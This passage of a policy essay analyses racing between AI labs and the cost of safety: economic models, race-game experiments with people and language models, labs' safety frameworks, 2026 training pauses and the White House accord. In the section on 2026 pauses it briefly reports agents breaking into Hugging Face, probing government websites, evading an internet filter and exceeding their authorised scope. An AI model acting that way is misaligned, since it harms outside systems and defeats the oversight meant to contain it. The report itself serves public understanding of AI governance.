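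A firm has to weigh this cost against the risk it avoids by staying at the threshold. The comparison gives two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, here 10% and 20% a year. The table shows what each course is worth to a firm, in multiples of its current yearly profit, assuming that the risk above the threshold is constant and the firm discounts future profits by 25% a year.

| Yearly risk of disaster above the threshold | Both race | Both keep pace with safety | What can last |
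|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 6.7 | Only racing |
| 15% | 5 | 6.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 25% | 3.3 | 6.7 | Only pacing |

When the risk is 5%, a firm that races forever gets a payoff of at least 10 whatever its rival does, so neither firm would keep a promise to hold back.

At 15%, both firms prefer that both pace themselves, but a firm that slows down alone gives up profits and still faces the risk, because its rival goes past the threshold. This is the stag hunt again, and a conditional commitment can solve it. Each firm keeps pace with safety as long as the other has always done so, and races forever after any breach.

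When the risk is 25%, a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival will never stop racing. Until the rival catches up, the leader alone determines whether anyone is above the threshold, so by slowing down it avoids a 25-point risk and gives up only 20 points of growth. Joint pacing is then stable, and permanent racing by both firms no longer is.

If the risk grows with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an "effective hazard", the constant risk that would make racing from the threshold worth the same. More patient firms then give more weight to the high risks they would meet later in a race, which favours pacing. Faster safety progress also makes holding back easier, because firms give up less growth by staying at the threshold. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the dividing lines would fall from 10% and 20% to 5% and 10%, and firms facing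 a 15% risk would move from the middle case to the last case.

These results assume that both firms agree about the risk, so they do not cover Carlsmith's case of an actor who doubts the danger and rushes regardless. Cooperation between firms is also not always as safe as it could be, because for some values in the middle case they can do better by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

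### Progress that rivals cannot see

Companies often finish a model months before they release it. Suppose a rival sees a firm's progress only after a delay *L*, when the firm deploys its model. A firm that secretly races during this time builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before the rival can respond. If *g* is 0.5 and *L* is six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed progress, and the firm can keep it even after the rival starts racing.

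The effect depends on the risk. In the example, pacing cannot last if the risk is below 10%, however short the delay, and it can last at any delay if the risk is 20% or more. Between these values, pacing can last only up to a maximum delay, which is about eight months at a risk of 11% and about four years at 15%. Secrecy is therefore most damaging where firms have only a slight preference for pacing.

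Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through embedded evaluators. However, they assume that an internal model earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. The assumption about danger is doubtful, because OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A company can also benefit from an unreleased model by using it to design the next one, which makes hiding progress more tempting than in their analysis.

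### Three labs and a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much faster labs develop AI when they compete than when they follow a common rule. The model covers the period between the first AI that automates machine learning engineering and the first AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research throughout this period. Another 5% goes to safety research and the rest to serving customers.

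Slower research gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each new level of capability, but it also lengthens the time people spend living with models that are already dangerous. In Gan's main case the first effect is larger. Gan calls the net benefit *V*, the "value of a month". If *V* is 1%, one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) by 0.01.

A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab stood to gain. If there is no catastrophe, each lab ends up with a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth Π. A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning it. When all the labs are racing, each stops speeding up where

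*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

The symbols mean the following:

- *N* is the number of labs, here 3.
- *r* is the rate at which a lab discounts the future, here 0.25% a month.
- κ is the advantage of a head start. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by *e*^κ. With κ at 0.075, a lead of one year multiplies them by about 2.5.
- π is the prize as a share of everything the labs stand to gain, Π/(Π + *NB*), here 0.5.

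The condition comes from comparing what a single lab gains and loses by arriving a month earlier. It gains 0.25% from getting its reward sooner. Its chance of winning also rises from 33.3% to about 35%, and because the prize is worth three times its ordinary business, this raises its expected reward by 2.5%, for a total gain of 2.75%. The lab's extra speed adds to the hazard, but only at one of three labs, so it counts *V*/3 against this gain. It stops speeding up when *V*/3 reaches 2.75%, or *V* reaches about 8.3%.

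Under a common rule, all the labs arrive earlier or later together, so going faster improves nobody's chance of winning. The rule also takes account of the hazard at all three labs, so its stopping point is *V* = *r*, or 0.25% a month. A racing lab accepts a month of delay only if the delay is 33 times as valuable for safety as the common rule requires.

| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
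|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs race, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |

The first row is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then chose κ so that racing labs would spend 50% of their compute on research. Gan calls the calibration illustrative, and it does not estimate the risk at any real lab. It shows what a common rule would change if labs were racing this hard, but not whether they are.

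The common rule's 0.06% eventually allows a lot of research, because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. After 69 months a lab has nearly 2,900 times as much as at the start. If compute grew more slowly, the same share would mean a much longer wait. The rule maximises only the labs' own expected gains, so it leaves out the benefits that customers lose by waiting and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

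Labs race in this model because they compete for a prize and because each ignores the danger it creates for the others. If the prize went to a random lab, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 12%. If the labs still competed for the prize but each counted all the hazard from its own research, the probability would fall to 33%. Perfect liability could have roughly this second effect, though ordinary liability is unlikely to after a catastrophe. Labs put half their compute into research only when both causes are present. The same condition implies that labs race harder when there are more of them, and that they would slow down if they published every finding immediately.

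These results weaken but do not reverse when the danger is lower. When Gan sets the probability of catastrophe in a full-speed race at 25%, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%. A racing lab then requires a month of delay to add 6.9 times as much safety as the rule would require, instead of 33 times. The prize explains 44% of the gap between racing and the common rule, compared with 65% in the main case, averaged over the two orders in which one can remove the causes.

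If the probability is below about 12%, no value of κ makes labs choose the 50% share that Gan assumed. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%, although Gan argues that the probability should be higher in a full-speed race, which those estimates do not assume. The model also fails to reproduce the 50% share if the period would last less than about 13 months at full speed. Someone who thinks the danger is small, or that the period will pass within a year, should put little weight on the exact numbers.

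### One lab holds back, or all spend more on safety

Gan also calculates what one lab achieves by holding back while its two rivals choose their own best response. The table uses the main case, in which the probability of catastrophe is 75% if nobody holds back.

| Research share of the lab that holds back | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe if one lab holds back | Catastrophe if all three do | Part of the common rule's gain |
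|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

If only one of the three labs almost stops research, it achieves 27% of what the common rule would. A lab that valued safety for its own sake might think that worth doing, but it would bear the whole burden of holding back.

The rivals in the table slow down somewhat, contrary to the common fear that they would speed up to exploit the opening. This result depends on the size of the prize. If one of three labs takes a small step back, the others slow down when the prize is worth more than three times a lab's ordinary business and speed up when it is worth less. In Gan's main case the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so the model gives no firm prediction about how real rivals would respond to modest restraint.

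A rule could instead require every lab to do more safety research without limiting its speed. Suppose each lab has to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%. The alignment tax, as a share of capability spending, rises from 10% to 33%. Racing labs respond by raising the share of compute they spend on capability research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 53.6%. With the same 25% safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1%.

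The labs speed up because safety research makes speed less dangerous. Something similar happens if researchers get better at safety. When Gan makes safety research 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their original speed, but they speed up and it falls only to 66%. In the cases Gan reports with more productive safety research, faster racing cancels 26 to 34% of the reduction in risk.

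The 53.6% figure probably exaggerates the size of this effect, though its direction is more credible. Labs that put 25% of their compute into safety and 75% into research have none left for customers, and Gan's model includes no penalty for this. A real lab needs revenue to pay for its computers, so it could not take all the extra research compute from its customers.

Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In the model, the audits could reduce the risk by making labs do more or better safety work, but they would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from arriving early.

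Gan argues that even a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, since each lab would gain by breaking it. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms can keep such a pledge if the danger is large enough. They disagree mainly because their models treat time differently. Gan's labs choose one research share for the whole period, so they cannot punish a lab that cheats, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a breach and start racing again. Gan lists the absence of such responses among the model's limits.

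### Rules for the companies that adapt a model

Many companies buy access to a general-purpose model and adapt it for hospitals, law firms or banks. A government could regulate these companies instead of the developer, since they are the last to change the product before customers use it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that this approach can make the product less safe.

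In the paper's model, a developer first invests in an AI model's performance and safety. A specialist company then improves both and sells the product, and the two companies share the revenue. The table shows the paper's simplest case, in which each unit of performance or safety brings in one unit of revenue, the companies split the revenue equally, and an investment costs the square of its size.

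| Rule | Developer's safety investment | Safety of the final product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Without a rule, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. A legal minimum of 0.4 reduces safety, even though the product would exceed it without the rule. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 whatever happens, so it stops investing in safety. The specialist then does all the safety work, but only enough to reach 0.4. The developer's profit rises slightly and the specialist's falls by more than a third.

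Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule backfires in this way whenever costs follow a quadratic formula like the one above and both companies would find it profitable to invest in safety and performance without any rule. In their simulations, the effect persists even when the companies can renegotiate how they split the revenue. It occurs only if the required minimum is no higher than the level the market would have reached anyway, and not if the rule binds the developer alone.

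Stronger minimums for both companies can leave both better off, as in the last row. Each would gain if both invested more, but without a rule the specialist would cut back its own work once the developer did more. The developer foresees this and does not do the extra work. The rule commits both companies to investing more, so in this model they would even pay to have it. This is another possible reason, besides sincere concern or a wish to exclude competitors, for a company to ask for regulation that costs it money.

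In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studies a similar chain in which several competing companies adapt the same model, and finds no backfiring. For example, if a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice, the agency's own reputation suffers. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. Competition therefore generally leads these companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

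The developer in Tsoy's model bears none of the accident costs. It gains from safety only because its customers will pay more for a safer model, and it gets only part of that added value when they bargain over the price. So it may invest too little. The customers would together be willing to pay it for more safety, but they don't because each bargains separately. A legal minimum for either the developer or its customers raises safety if it is stricter than what the companies already do. If it is much too strict, customers may refuse to use the model or the developer may leave the market.

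Tsoy attributes the different result to Laufer and colleagues using a simple cost formula and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The timing may also matter, because in Tsoy's model the developer invests before it negotiates the price, so it gets a worse price if it skimps on safety. Nobody has tested which of the two models describes real AI companies better, so a government that regulated only the companies adapting models would be taking a risk.

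Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement. The result fits toxic replies and bad advice, where a careless company bears much of the harm it causes. In Gan's model, each lab bears only part of the danger it creates, and competition makes safety worse.

### People in a race game

All these models assume that developers calculate their best choice correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied what people actually do. They recruited participants on Prolific, a website for online studies, and paired them. Each participant played a company developing a technology, and in each round chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice.

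Safe development moved a player forward one step and Unsafe development one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more in every round. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100, or the two shared it if they were level.

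Each Unsafe choice also increased the player's own risk of a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned. Only a player who won or tied could suffer one. The researchers set the maximum risk, for a player who chose Unsafe in every round, at 10%, 60% or 90%. In a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice was enough to win the whole prize, and it carried only a 10% risk of a setback even when the maximum was 90%.

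The researchers preregistered two main predictions, and the data supported neither. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured separately, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not. They added the 10% condition later.

The findings behind the paper's title come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after these predictions had failed. The analyses covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. The clearest pattern was that participants tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the fullest analysis, an Unsafe choice by the opponent multiplied the odds that the participant would choose Unsafe by about 1.8 when the two players were level and the participant had just chosen Safe.

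The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe. But this result barely reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis and missed it in another. The researchers also warn that a player's choice depends on the whole earlier race, so these patterns don't establish cause and effect.

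The game differs from an AI race in ways that affect the conclusion. Until the setback, two players who both chose Unsafe earned more in each round than two who both chose Safe. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the alignment tax matters most for dangers that fall on everyone. The players were online participants competing for small sums, not company directors who answer to investors.

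Still, the failed prediction about risk is relevant to proposals for heavier fines or liability, which also try to make unsafe choices more costly to whoever makes them. At its main setting, an evolutionary model of the same game, in which successful strategies spread, predicted that the share of Unsafe choices would fall from 98% at a maximum risk of 60% to 1.9% at 90%. People's choices did not change nearly that much. If developers are similar, their rivals' behavior may influence them more than the size of the penalty, but a single experiment that found no significant difference is weak evidence for this.

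### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-player game and compared their play with the human records. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

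GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time, almost the same rate as people, but in different sequences. The researchers grouped all the races by their pattern of moves and found eleven common patterns. Human players produced all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three mostly safe ones. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people did next. For GPT-5-nano the best predictor was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the maximum risk.

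The researchers also tested whether a language model could follow the game by putting 685 questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and worked out expected payoffs only 17% of the time. In another test with Qwen, they replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q. The background story affected its choices only when P meant Safe, though the game was identical.

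In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But when the prompt described the company's executive as willing to take large risks, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues describe all their findings as exploratory. Results that depend this much on the model and the wording of the prompt are poor evidence of how people who run AI companies would behave, so simulated races between language models can't yet show whether developers would pay an alignment tax.

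## Have developers kept costly safety promises?

The previous section modelled how a self-interested company would treat a promise to bear an alignment tax. Companies have made many kinds of safety promises since 2023, so there is also a record of what they did afterwards.

In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team doing this work had never received close to that share. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. Few later promises included a figure that anyone could check this way.

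### The White House commitments of 2023

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities, sharing information about risks, rewarding outsiders who report flaws and protecting model weights against theft. None required a company to train more slowly or give up a release, so a company could keep them all without falling far behind its rivals.

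Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the commitments, such as whether a company lets only the staff who need its model weights access them. Two of the researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only material the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole group settled the rest by discussion.

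The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

The scores for individual questions are more useful here, because some promises cost much more than others. Every company described what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. Protection of model weights had the lowest score of the eight commitments, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero for it. (The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another; the companies' individual scores fit the lower figure.) Good security is expensive and customers rarely notice it, so we would expect the low score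 if companies economise on costly promises. But a company with good security also has a reason not to describe it in public.

The study's main limit is that a company scored zero if it kept a promise without publishing anything about it, although only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Other choices made the scores too generous. Companies that don't produce images or audio automatically passed the questions on watermarking, and Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. The researchers also could not tell whether a company would have done the same without promising anything. The 53% therefore measures how much companies disclosed, and may be too low or too high as a measure of what they did.

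### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise that could cost them much more, with no upper limit. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, defining the level of risk it considered intolerable. Each also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level.

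Some developers struggled even to publish the document. Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, had only a draft ready in February 2025. It said it would publish a final version within three months but did not do so until August.

Twelve companies have published safety frameworks since the Seoul summit. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded them on 65 weighted criteria based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. The scores were low, which the researchers think may be natural in such a young field. They assessed only the written frameworks, not whether the companies had followed them. More seriously, they found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company will decide or tell whether it has kept its word.

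*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes two ways to check whether a company has kept its safety commitments. A reviewer can grade each commitment as written, but many commitments are hard to measure, so the reviewer has to interpret a good deal. Alternatively, the company or a firm it hires can first turn each commitment into specific controls, as companies do for financial audits. For example, a promise of strong security could become a rule that two people must approve every copy of the model weights. A reviewer can easily check whether staff follow that rule. But the company would have a large part in writing the controls, and could choose ones it already meets.

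### How the promises became conditional

Anthropic had promised to pause even before the Seoul summit. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required a set of safeguards for each level of capability, and the company said it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not provide them in time. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent.

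In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. It wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, because Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

The version of Anthropic's safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 no longer contains the pledge to pause development if safeguards are inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic now relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports instead. Over two and a half years, the exception to the pledge widened from competition with a rogue state to competition with any careless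 rival, and then with any rival close behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that American laboratories are usually only a few months apart, so that last exception probably applies most of the time.

Other companies' frameworks contain similar clauses. The table gives the operative condition in each, with the date of the version that contains it.

| Framework | What would loosen the promise | Who would judge |
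|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | Anthropic has no significant lead over a competitor | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Google DeepMind |
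| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | The same harm is already possible without Meta's model | Meta |

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. The company wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" in such a case, but only after confirming that the rival's release had actually changed the danger and announcing the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face, so the clause may change.

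In a shorter clause, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Meta has no separate clause about rivals, but it measures danger by whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a competitor released an equally dangerous model first, Meta's own model could therefore become acceptable under Meta's rules.

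xAI's framework of August 2025 includes a fixed limit instead. The company would deploy a model only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. No rival's conduct can loosen this limit, but a model that lies 45% of the time would pass, so the promise is unlikely to cost much.

The conditional clauses are reasonable for a single company that does not want to bear the alignment tax alone, but when several companies adopt them, the least careful company can lower the level of safeguards for everyone. Suppose OpenAI and Google DeepMind each spend 8 on safeguards for a certain capability, and a third company releases a model after spending 2. OpenAI could cut its spending to 3 and still be more protective than the third company. Google DeepMind would then see two developers without comparable safeguards and could cut its spending too. Both companies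 would still be following their own frameworks.

The clauses also differ from the conditional commitment described earlier, in which A accepts the alignment tax for as long as B does. They can release A if B is careless, but they don't oblige A to do anything if B is careful. Anthropic's statement in June 2026 that it expected to slow down if others verifiably did so comes closer to such an obligation.

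Law can also lead companies to promise less. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company that writes a stricter framework risks more penalties, so it has a reason to make only modest promises in the legal document. Anthropic's separate document for California, which Mowshowitz criticises, may be an example. A legislature could avoid this by setting the minimum safety requirements itself.

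### What companies gave up in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted costly pauses that no law required, even as they weakened their written safety promises. The companies paused for different reasons and lengths of time.

OpenAI's first pause followed an accident, the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to Axios, Altman said it was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and that it forced the company to pause its own model training. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's own post *Path to Astra* reports that the company also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company attributed the slowdown to security and alignment concerns.

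Part of the August slowdown tested an earlier promise. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt development of any model at its highest danger level, Critical, until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity. Reuters reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI classed the model as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it to selected customers two days later, but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The framework seems to have changed what OpenAI did, but for less than a month. OpenAI itself ran the tests, wrote the new controls and decided they were good enough.

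The September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents in the summer, when OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI was responding to something that had already gone wrong.

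OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Altman and Brockman wrote in a 30 November statement that the pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". They did not quantify this or give the length of the pause, so outsiders cannot judge how large a sacrifice it was.

OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and 9to5Google reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Both companies had probably prepared these launches before they knew of OpenAI's pause, so the launches don't show that they exploited it, but they do show that OpenAI could not expect anyone to wait for it.

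OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to Reuters, which cited The Wall Street Journal, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This time the company acted on a test result before the public had access to the model, which is how the safety frameworks are supposed to work. But OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to hold the model back, since a business that asked it to tidy one folder would not want it to change others.

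Anthropic had also slowed some of its work in August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, announced on 30 November, is different because Amodei says it was not a response to any incident. He writes that the company had decided its alignment and security had to improve before it trained its next generation of models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial". If two American companies are three months apart, six weeks is half the leader's advantage. Against a Chinese company that is six to twelve months behind,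 it is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead.

The real loss of time may be smaller. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic has continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei admits will make up some of the delay, though by no means all. The company has also used the time to fix more than 18,000 internal security problems and to start training sensitive models on isolated computers, which makes the weights harder to steal. Some of that work protects its trade secrets, so Anthropic would have had reason to do it even without concern for alignment.

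Anthropic has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account. This could cost it more than the training delay, since a model earns nothing from customers who can't buy it. The same article reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Those releases came before Anthropic announced its delay, so they were not a response to it, but they suggest that the delay began during a fast race.

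It's hard to know how far these examples generalise. Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field, so they may have been using up some of their lead, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". Anthropic had also just raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares on 19 November, so it could afford to wait. There is little evidence about companies that are behind. The nearest case is Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that it had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. He mentioned the delay while implying that the industry did not need to slow down together.

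A company may also pause when no promise requires it. In February, Anthropic weakened its written promise by dropping its pledge to pause, but in November it still delayed its training run. This could mean that its leaders' convictions matter more than their documents, or that companies find it easier to choose their own delays than to submit to a rule. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Rivals can therefore see that Anthropic was willing to wait six weeks this winter, but they have no assurance that it will wait next time.

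In Part 2, Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see. Nobody outside the company can count how often it faced a choice between its mission and profit and took the profitable option.

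### The White House accord

In the middle of these pauses, on 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document that the companies signed voluntarily. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

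- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems;
- an internal team that checks these controls and makes sure that staff fix any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
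- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the teams and auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet and set standards and best practices. They and Trump wrote that, as the technology evolves, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws ..." (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

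Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it adds no regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company that ignores it faces no fine. The signatories did not appoint a common auditor or agree on a single way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. One company could therefore hire a strict auditor and another a lenient one, and both could claim to have complied.

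The accord may change little at the most careful companies. Mowshowitz writes that the major laboratories already test their models before release and that third-party testing is now normal too. The accord could raise the minimum standard for other companies, but audits alone do not slow the race in Gan's model.

The accord also requires less than Anthropic and OpenAI had promised two weeks earlier. Both had pledged to admit embedded evaluators, but an auditor under the accord only has to assess the controls. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, but according to Mowshowitz, after eleven weeks neither company had given them the full access it promised.

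The government has followed up on the accord without making it stricter. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, whose stated purpose is to keep the United States in the lead. It is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies, and the White House announced the first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

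| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet and review compliance |

These deadlines correct one fault of the 2023 commitments, which had no timetable. Anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor, but it will be harder to learn what the auditor found. Wang and colleagues had recommended that companies publish a report on the steps they had taken to fulfil such a commitment six months after making it. For the accord, that report would be due at the end of March 2027, but the milestones CNA lists do not include a public report.

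## Can cheating be detected and answered in time?

Most of the promises in the previous section were hard to check because the companies held the evidence. In the two-developer example, a fine of 5 reliably deters cheating only if the chance of detection is above 60%, so enforcing an alignment tax requires evidence that a cheater can't easily hide. Most proposals rely on compute for this evidence.

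Chips are easier to track than algorithms, which a researcher can memorise, or model weights, which a thief can copy onto a few hard drives. Inspectors can count chips, and a data centre full of them uses a lot of electricity and gives off a lot of heat. Frontier developers also need them in large numbers. Analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed, one chip would need almost 80,000 years to perform the 10^27 operations used to train today's frontier models, and 100,000 chips would need about nine and a half months.

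### From the factory to the data centre

Production of these chips depends on a few companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and does most of the packaging that joins them to their memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that this concentration makes it feasible to monitor production of new chips or, in the worst case, to halt it.

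| Stage | Who can check | Checks in use | Proposed checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | Governments that license their export | Export controls on advanced machines | No machines for any factory outside the agreement |
| Chip factories | The host government, or inspectors from other members | Companies' own production and sales records | Factory inspections and a register that follows each chip |
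| Shipping and resale | Customs officers and the US Commerce Department | Export licences, seizures, prosecutions | A location check on each exported chip |
| Data centres | Chip makers, governments, outside researchers | Chip makers' audits of some customers, satellite images | Inspectors on site and tamper-proof cameras |
| The work the chips do | Inspectors with access to the machines | Operators' own logs | Repeating parts of a training run, measuring power and network traffic, limits built into the chip |

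Current checks mostly serve American export controls, which aim to keep the best chips out of China. They don't test whether a developer in either country trains its models safely.

### Known chips, new chips and hidden chips

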